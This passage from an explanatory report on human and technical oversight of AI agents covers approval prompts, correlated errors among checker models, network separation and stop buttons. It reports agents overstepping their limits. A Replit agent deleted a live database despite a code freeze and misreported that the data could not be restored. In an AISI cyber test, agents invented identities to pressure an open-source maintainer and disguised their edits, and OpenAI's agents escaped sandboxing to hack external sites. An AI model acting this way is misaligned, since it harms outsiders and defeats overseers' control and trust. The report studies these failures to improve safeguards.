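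This evidence comes from real projects, where mistakes have consequences, which is a large advantage over the tester study. But users chose their own mode, and this could bias the comparison. Developers may turn on manual approval because they are about to do something risky, such as changing a live database. Serious harm would then be more common in manual sessions even if both safeguards worked equally well. The bias could also go the other way if people use auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks. A randomised test would avoid this problem, because Anthropic would assign the mode by chance and both groups would do a similar mix of work.

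The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, which alone could make them misleading. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because blocked commands trigger flags, the rate is 2.4%. These rates match Anthropic's, yet the two modes in this example are equally safe. Nothing suggests this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing how many sessions each mode had and what share the system flagged. It would also help to know how many harmful commands in "manual" sessions produced a prompt, since many users had allow-rules broad enough to skip it.

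Anthropic published these findings while justifying a change to its own product, and the change has commercial benefits. The company says that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The data are still worth considering, because the tester study gives its counts and the survey by Wu and colleagues, who had no stake in auto mode, supports the same conclusion about inattention. Willison readily accepts that constantly asking users for confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands and wants more independent verification of Anthropic's security claims.

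### What "human approval required" secures

A rule requiring human approval makes an agent pause before acting, provided that software enforces the rule and no standing permission bypasses it. The pause gives someone the chance to refuse, and the organisation can record who responded. Based on evidence from Claude Code, it stops perhaps one in seven clearly dangerous commands. An approval prompt therefore does constrain an agent, but far less than most people would expect from the words "human approval". Rule writers can narrow the gap by naming the actions that need approval, stating whether a standing permission counts, and requiring seeded tests.

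Asking for approval less often should also help, because errors then make up a larger share of the cases a person sees, as they did when the benefits office's files were screened. The reviewer in that example would catch only about 1% of dangerous commands if one in 100 were dangerous. If software decided 95 of the 100 and sent her the other five, including the dangerous one, she would catch about 43%.

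One result from Yan's experiment goes against this. In a third group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. These users blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. Going from 18 prompts to ten may be too small a change to matter in an 11-minute session. Or people may only become suspicious of an action if they know the software has flagged it as suspicious.

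The difference between 3% and 39% suggests that the size of each decision matters as well as the number of decisions. A plan describes the agent's intentions in ordinary language, early enough that changing course is easy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that oversight of each action is already under strain, and lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is easier to reconcile with the 13.6% catch rate given that such changes are rarer and the user knows what she stands to lose, but Anthropic has published no catch rate for reviews of that kind.

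Asking people to approve larger decisions has its own weaknesses. In the same survey, 55% found large changes across many files difficult to review, and *Waypoint* cites research in which reading a plausible plan beforehand increased misplaced trust. A plan can also leave out the harmful step. Anthropic describes an incident from its own records in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent moved to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own machine. Most people would have approved a plan to "clean up old branches", and only a separate prompt for the deletion would have shown them what they were agreeing to.

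## Adding a second check: two people, a second model or a filter

An organisation whose reviewers or approval prompts miss too much can add another check behind them. How much this helps depends partly on whether the checks miss the same cases. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of what gets past the first, so only 1% gets past both. A third independent check of the same quality would cut that to 0.1%. Checks that tend to miss the same cases let more through, and this can happen even when they have different names, owners and software.

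### Two people for one face match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a second person to check matches from remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. In the text on the European Commission's website, a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Either person can therefore stop a false match. If each wrongly confirms ten false matches in 100, and their mistakes are independent, about one false match in 100 leads to action. But either person can also stop a true match. If each wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, again independently, the pair loses almost 10% of them.

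The Act does not define "separately". One of its recitals suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a log shows that two people responded, but not that both studied the faces. An officer who sees that a colleague has confirmed the match has a reason to agree and move on. Both officers also start from the match proposed by the system. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a person who reads a machine's answer before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. For the rule to help much, each officer should at least record an answer before seeing the other's. A stricter procedure would show each officer several similar faces without revealing which one the system picked.

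Even two officers who never speak will share some mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the false matches are poor likenesses, which each officer wrongly confirms 2% of the time, and half are near-doubles, which each wrongly confirms 18% of the time. Each officer's overall miss rate is still 10%. But both will wrongly confirm 0.04% of the poor likenesses and 3.24% of the near-doubles, an average of 1.64% rather than the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent. In general, the joint miss rate is the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of the officers' miss rates across cases, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. A second officer who checked the person's identity documents would catch more of the first officer's mistakes than one who studied the same two photographs again.

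The double check does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings a false match can lead to arrest or refusal at the border, and a single reviewer may be a weak safeguard, as the London police's record with live matches suggests. The exception is easiest to defend where waiting for a second officer would let a dangerous person escape. The rest of Article 14 still applies, but the exception requires no substitute check.

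### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers have long faced this problem with physical safety equipment. An oil platform may have two shutdown valves so that one works if the other sticks, but the same corrosion or the same maintenance error can disable both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe what is perhaps the most common way to allow for this, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model divides each part's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause, and assumes that a shared cause disables every duplicate at once. The beta factor, β, is the fraction with a shared cause. For two checks that each miss a share p of harmful cases,

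joint misses ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If each check misses 10% of harmful cases and a tenth of those misses share a cause (β = 0.1), both checks miss 1% of harmful cases through the shared cause and 0.81% (9% × 9%) independently, so about 1.8% get past both. The table gives the results for other values of β with the same 10% miss rate.

| Misses with a shared cause (β) | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
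|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Extra checks cannot reduce the rate of joint misses below βp, which is why the third check adds so little once β reaches 10%. Shared causes also matter more as the individual checks improve. If two checks each miss 1% of cases and their misses are independent, 0.01% of cases get past both. If a tenth of the misses share a cause, about 0.11% of cases do, or 11 times as many.

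Designers have tended to choose low values for β. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, staff training and differences in design. The answers give a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and valves, and 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that connect them. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

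In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and shared ones. They estimated β at 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, where an industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. They concluded that earlier predictions for duplicated safety systems may have been too optimistic.

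### The limit on credit in IEC 61508

Parts can also fail because of a mistake in their specification, design or software. IEC 61508 calls these failures systematic. They have no predictable rate, so engineers cannot simply multiply their probabilities. The standard instead grades each part from 1 to 4 for "systematic capability", a measure of confidence that its makers have avoided or controlled such mistakes.

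On this scale, a group of duplicated parts can rate at most one level above its lowest-rated member, however many parts it contains (Reeve 2014, *Systematic Capability for Elements*). Two sensors at level 2 can reach level 3 together, but adding a third at level 2 can't raise the rating further. To claim the extra level, the designer must justify the parts' independence with an analysis of common causes of failure. *Rationale*, a guide from the chipmaker Microchip, lists ways to achieve that independence: different methods, different technologies, no shared components or power supply, and no shared maintenance or test procedures. The 61508 Association expects a new edition of the standard in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

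An AI model's errors resemble systematic failures more than the failure of a worn-out valve. Two copies of a model with the same instructions and input will tend to make the same mistake, just as two copies of a program contain the same bug. Under IEC 61508, the second copy would receive no credit without evidence that it is independent of the first. Article 14(5) specifies the number of verifiers but doesn't require evidence that they are independent.

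### The overlap between people and a classifier

In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones. Anthropic's classifier judged the same 1,053 commands as the testers. The study reports how often each caught what the other missed, which makes it possible to measure a real pair of checks.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
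| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If their failures had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about the same share of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16. They refused six, or 5.2%. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if every command was a separate case, but the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. Some commands may look routine to both people and software.

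Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, 110 (10.4%) got past both the person and the classifier. Adding the classifier to the person cut the misses from 86.4% to 10.4%, but adding the person to the classifier barely helped, since the classifier alone missed only 11.0%. Shared failures only partly explain this. Even if the two had failed independently, 9.5% of the commands would have got past both, because a person who catches so few dangerous commands can't add much to any other check.

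The testers also had no classifier to rely on. A developer who knows that software has already screened a command may look at it less carefully, so even 5.2% may be too high an estimate of what her review adds.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, and several research groups have measured how often different models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing records of models answering multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the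 same company agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and underlying designs.

Two models can agree above the random rate without sharing a flaw, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out cases in which only one model is wrong, which are the cases where a second model helps. Kim and colleagues therefore tested checking directly, using one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company or family.

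Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing in common, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller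 Qwen).

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. If that trend continues, a model that usefully checks another today could become less useful as both improve. The study shows a correlation and does not establish that making a judge less similar would make it better. Goel and colleagues also note that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, which would help a checker however similar the two models are.

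The models in both 2025 papers are now several generations old. In 2026, Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

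effective votes = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was hardly more accurate than its best member. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion, since the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which they had disagreed.

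### Choosing a different company's model

Buying the second model from another company reduces the overlap in errors. Among 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

However, lower correlation does not guarantee many fewer joint misses. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

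Their formula for joint misses explains why. If the two models miss shares p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose both models miss 10%. Cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second model that misses only 5% reduces them to 2.9%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from a rival. In the beta-factor model, joint misses of 3.3% to 4.2% correspond to a β of roughly 28% to 39%, far above the IEC 61508 checklist's maximum of 10%.

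Redundancy can still be worthwhile at such levels. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, for deciding whether to authorise a missile launch, and made many of the same mistakes. This time AI coding agents wrote it, using a range of models and three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed an initial screening were tested on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, taking a majority vote within groups of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The improvement was still much smaller than it would have been with independent failures, which would have brought the average below one.

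It may also be possible to choose models by how different they are in practice. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well the responses of 38 models compressed together, on the theory that text from similar processes shares more structure. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

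### When a separate model is a separate check

A second model is a separate check to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Its catch rate on errors in general can be a poor guide to this. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of one indicates independence. If a checker misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the first model's errors, the ratio is three. That checker is still well worth having, because it stops 70% of the first model's errors. Anthropic's testers had a ratio of only 1.1 relative to the classifier, but they missed nearly everything. A rule that required only independence would favour the testers over that checker.

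Where nobody has measured the overlap, the design gives some indication of it. Ghanem lists six things that two models may share: training data, a common ancestor model, training methods and vendor, surrounding tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using a different vendor changes only some of these, because companies train on much of the same public text. Giving each part of a system its own name and product page changes none of them, and it doesn't change the system's legal class under the Commission's draft either.

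How well each check works also depends on the information it receives, as it does for human reviewers. If the benefits office adds a second model that reads only the first model's summary of each case, the second model cannot detect that the summary left out a payslip.

A filter with fixed rules can differ more from a language model than a second model does. The office's filter could block any change to a claimant's bank account that the claimant has not confirmed by phone, however persuasive the model's explanation. Ghanem argues that such tools can restore independence for the types of fault they cover. They don't catch faults that nobody anticipated, and every check can pass the same error if the office has misunderstood the benefit rules. Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures their agents shared to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had received.

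It takes many planted errors to show that two checks rarely miss the same error. If an office plants 300 errors and none gets past both checks, it can be about 95% confident that the two together miss fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. A provider that multiplies two miss rates of 1% and advertises a combined rate of 0.01% would need to plant about 30,000 errors, with none getting past both checks, to support its claim with the same confidence.

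## Separating AI systems from networks, data and weapons

A reviewer, a classifier or a second model can stop a harmful action only if it recognises the action as harmful. Separation does not depend on recognising harm. For example, an agent with no connection to a benefits office's payment system cannot use that system, even if the agent has misread a file, followed a stranger's malicious instructions or lost track of its task.

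### A missing route and a forbidden one

To act on another computer, an agent needs a chain of connections that carries its messages there, and usually a credential, such as a password or digital key. An organisation can withhold either. Physical separation means that no connection exists, as with a computer that has no network cable or radio. Logical separation leaves the hardware connected but uses software to restrict what the agent can do, for example through a firewall that drops its traffic or a database account that can read records but not change them.

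An agent can still use a route it has been instructed not to use. The instruction protects people only if the agent interprets it as intended and follows it throughout a task that may take hundreds of steps. The safety researcher Yan describes had left her agent able to delete her email. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted any email, even if it had misunderstood her just as badly.

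Separating an AI agent from other systems blocks useful actions along with harmful ones, so organisations usually leave it some access. The protection then depends on what the agent can do through that access. Suppose a benefits office gives its agent read-only access to payment records but also lets it send email. If the payments team's software automatically processes any cancellation form that arrives by email, the agent can stop a payment, even though the office's network diagram shows no way for it to change one.

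### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which lets customers create software by describing what they want. The agent deleted the app's live database, which according to SaaStr contained 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and his instructions not to change the code included eleven warnings in capital letters.

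Those warnings did not remove the agent's access. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that, at the time, Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app. An agent that could add test data could therefore also delete live records. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for not realising this.

The damage was smaller than it first looked because Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), after the agent told him he could not restore it. He described the app as a demo, though the data in it were real, and estimated that he lost around 100 hours of work. The backup limited the damage but did not make the deletion less likely.

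In a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". The feature began as a beta release, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent builds and experiments on a development database. It cannot modify the production database and sees live data only through a read-only copy, so an agent that ignored eleven warnings could destroy only test data.

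Replit's agent still has an indirect route to live data, because developers keep changing an app after they publish it. If the agent deletes a column from a table in the development database, Replit applies the deletion to the production database when the user next publishes. Before doing so, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. Some of these changes are easy to misjudge. For instance, if the agent renames a column, the data in it disappear unless the user confirms that the change is a rename. Users probably read the approval prompt more carefully than they read the 50th command in a coding session, since it appears only when they publish and tells them what they could lose.

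Users can also undo the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one developer found the new arrangement "a little annoying", and another suggested giving the live app the address of the development database. This would give the agent access to live data again. Some older apps went without the separation for months. Under Replit's previous system, a copied app shared one database with the original and the published versions of both. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Masad's post.

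### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks by giving them simulated networks to attack. In July 2026 it ran one of these tests 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs went outside the test and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

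AISI had isolated the agents from its own infrastructure by running them on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. But it had left their internet access open so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. AISI describes these choices as common practice in such tests.

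In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project run by volunteers. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind.

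No agent escaped from the sandbox, and AISI found no attempts to escape. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems but not the open-source maintainers, whom the agents could reach over the connection that AISI had left open. A tester can therefore truthfully say that it ran a test in a sandbox even if the test left outsiders exposed.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with other models. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents built on what they found.

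It is also unclear how far the agents disobeyed. OpenAI (2026) says that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

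Researchers interpret the episode differently in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that saying agents are "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, stresses that agents repeatedly chose routes that their operators had not authorised. The disagreement matters a great deal for how developers should train models but hardly matters for separation, because an agent with no route to the maintainer could not have contacted him, whether it was confused, disobedient or doing what the prompt implied.

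The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly accessed, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The vigilant people were outsiders who did not know that a test was under way. AISI had not prepared them and could not have counted on them.

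AISI is now giving its simulated networks the kind of fine-grained network controls that all its other evaluations already had. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and AISI is adding live monitoring. It admits that it judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

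Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing, but not by the attacks, since the classifiers were off too. Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", apart from the lack of purpose-built monitoring. Both can be right, since a test that cuts off the internet may underestimate what an attacker could do with it. Fine-grained controls are meant to keep most of the realism, but they will be hard to design. Much of the activity took place on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An agent may need GitHub to download a tool, but it can also use the site to open accounts and write to strangers. A control that allows or blocks whole websites cannot separate these uses, so AISI would need one that permits downloads and refuses everything else.

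### Openings that the testers did not intend

AISI chose to leave its connection open, but other testers have left theirs open by mistake. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and others, told models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real web address, and one model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Telling the model it was offline may have made this mistake more likely, because a model that believes it is offline has reason to assume that any site it can reach is fake.

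OpenAI's agents found a way out of a network that did restrict them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which the agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could use an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. Agents exploited unknown flaws in this service to make it send requests on their behalf. OpenAI rebuilt the service and tightened access to it in early July 2026, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that they also compromised an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

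Nolan (2026) reports another case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found evidence of agents reaching 12 more websites.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a path out of containment, tests by Anthropic and Meta had an accidental internet connection, and AISI opened its connection on purpose. These failures need different remedies. Irregular could have found its error by trying to load a public website from inside the test environment before starting. The same check would not have revealed OpenAI's problem, because its agents had no direct route to the internet. OpenAI would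 have had to examine every service its agents could use and determine what each one could reach.

OpenAI says it has since built controls meant to stop an agent from reaching the internet just by breaking into one service. An agent would then have to defeat at least two barriers, but the second adds little if both share a flaw, as two firewalls running the same software might.

Instructions still help. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If agents would otherwise make such an attempt in one run in ten, a 100-fold reduction would still leave one attempt in every 1,000 runs. The damage those remaining attempts could do would depend on what the agents could reach.

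### "Cloud-only" deployment and autonomous weapons

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement letting the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out, including directing autonomous weapons. It presents cloud-only deployment as a barrier to this use. The models run only in data centres, and OpenAI does not supply them for "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. According to OpenAI, powering a fully autonomous weapon "would require edge deployment".

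The argument for this is sound. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, so a drone that has to find and attack targets unaided needs to carry its own software. The Department cannot build such a drone around a model it has no copy of. Cloud hosting also lets OpenAI keep running and updating its own safety filters, which it might be unable to do on a computer inside a weapon.

But the argument assumes that a weapon is autonomous only if the model that makes the decisions is on board. A model in a data centre can send its output to a weapon over a network, as the table shows.

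| Possible use of the model | Does cloud-only deployment prevent it? |
|---|---|
| It runs on a drone and picks targets after the drone loses contact | Yes |
| It directs a drone that stays connected | No |
| It picks a target, and other software on the drone carries out the attack | No |
| It turns a commander's spoken order into instructions for drones | No |

Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine that can complete an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. If a cloud-hosted model selected the target instead and nobody reviewed its choice, no person would be involved at any stage, even though the model never left the data centre. OpenAI's stated limits prohibit this, but cloud hosting does not prevent it.

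Anthropic had rejected the same idea in its own talks with the Pentagon. According to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, someone suggested that keeping Anthropic's model in the cloud could settle the dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied that there was no longer a sharp line between cloud and edge, since networks linking drones on the battlefield can include cloud data centres. It also expected the military to keep drones as connected as possible, because a better connection gives a drone access to a more capable model. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in the matter, and its talks broke down over the analysis of bulk data on Americans. Its technical point is still valid, and OpenAI's published answers do not address a weapon that acts on output from the cloud.

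In a separate Pentagon project, a language model could affect weapons without being part of them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would turn battlefield commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for drones. People familiar with the plan said that it would not operate the swarm, choose targets or form part of the weapons. Several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation, according to The Decoder. Even in that role, the model's output would reach the drones, and a mistranslated order could send them to the wrong place. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* reports that OpenAI would supply only an open-source version of its model. If that is right, teams in the challenge could run the model on their own hardware, and a cloud-only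 rule in another contract would not affect them.

A rule could ban any data connection between an AI model and systems that select or attack targets. A person would then have to transfer each result by hand. That person might copy out a target list without checking it, but an inspector could at least test whether the connection existed.

### What the contract and the classifiers add

Besides cloud hosting, OpenAI cites the contract's wording, its own classifiers and the involvement of its security-cleared staff as safeguards.

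The contract lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where a law, a regulation or the Department's own policy requires human control. The main policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, does not prohibit autonomous weapons. As Transformer explains, it requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". OpenAI nonetheless describes its own limit as absolute.

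The Department can also rewrite its policies. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said nothing OpenAI had released would prevent this. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen its terms. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing autonomous systems cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version, but the sentence on human control mentions only "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date.

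OpenAI says its classifiers will help it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. A classifier can block a request that openly asks the model to guide a strike. A request to rank the vehicles in a set of images gives it much less evidence of the intended use, because the ranking could serve an intelligence briefing or a weapon. A source close to the negotiations told The Verge, as quoted by Transformer, that classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack, and that OpenAI could not use them to block anything the government considered legal. But OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. The parties have not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

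OpenAI's cleared staff might notice misuse that software misses, but The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points out that the company has not explained how they would oversee an organisation with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions about what the Pentagon does with its technology. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Termination would stop further use, but only after OpenAI had learned of the breach.

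Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could clarify its meaning. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, said he was "not confident in the language at all". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told a critic online that she did not agree she was obligated to share the wording. After several days of criticism, OpenAI published an amendment on 2 March that restricts domestic surveillance but does not change the clause on weapons.

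In September, a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced a version of the contract that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, took the phrase to mean models with few or no safeguards. OpenAI said that the wording came from a draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The version signed on 27 February has a section on mission models under the same heading, but all of the section's text is blacked out in the released copy.

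## Stop buttons and monitoring

An AI agent can do harm through any connection its operator leaves open, and the harm continues until someone stops the agent. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the person overseeing it interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

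### Halting in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, which in engineering is roughly a condition in which a system can remain without harming anyone. An industrial press has an obvious safe state, with the ram stopped and unable to fall. The designer can specify this state in advance, and it is the same whatever the press was making.

Software in the middle of a task may have no safe state to stop in. Suppose a benefits office has an agent move 1,000 claimants to a new payment system. The agent cancels all the old payments first and then sets up the new ones. If an official presses stop after the 600th new payment, the other 400 claimants get no money next month. The developer could prevent this by having the agent move one claimant at a time and having the software undo any move it cannot finish.

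Safely stopping a system that is sending messages is harder, because nobody can unsend them. If a hospital's system has told 300 of 500 patients that their clinic has moved, stopping it means the other 200 will go to the wrong building. It may be safest to let the system finish.

Stopping software that dispatches ambulances can lead to deaths, because people keep calling. The safe state is one in which human dispatchers have taken over and know which ambulances are already on their way. The software's provider can't create that state alone. If an ambulance service lets most of its dispatchers go because the software does their work, it no longer has a safe state, even if the stop button still works.

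### California's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest AI models, before they started training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

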